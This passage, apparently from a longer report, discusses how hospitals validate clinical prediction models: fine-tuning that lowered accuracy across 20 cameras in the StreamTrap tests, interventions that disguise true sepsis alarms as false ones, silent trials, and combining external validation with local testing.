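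Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. In the StreamTrap tests, ordinary fine-tuning on data from past months lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras. A hospital should therefore treat a locally tuned model as a new version and retest it on patients whose data was not used for tuning.

Testing becomes harder once staff act on the model's output. If an alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. *From bedside to bench* acknowledges that validating a tool after deployment is difficult, but still considers external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a similar view and adds that good results on a hospital's past records do not by themselves justify using a model at the bedside.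 It recommends a silent trial as an intermediate step.

These objections apply only if local tests replace external validation rather than add to it. Results from many hospitals can reveal a rare failure that no single hospital has enough patients to detect. They can also save each hospital from testing a model that has already failed at similar hospitals. A small hospital could also use the shrinkage methods described earlier to combine its own few labels with results from similar hospitals.
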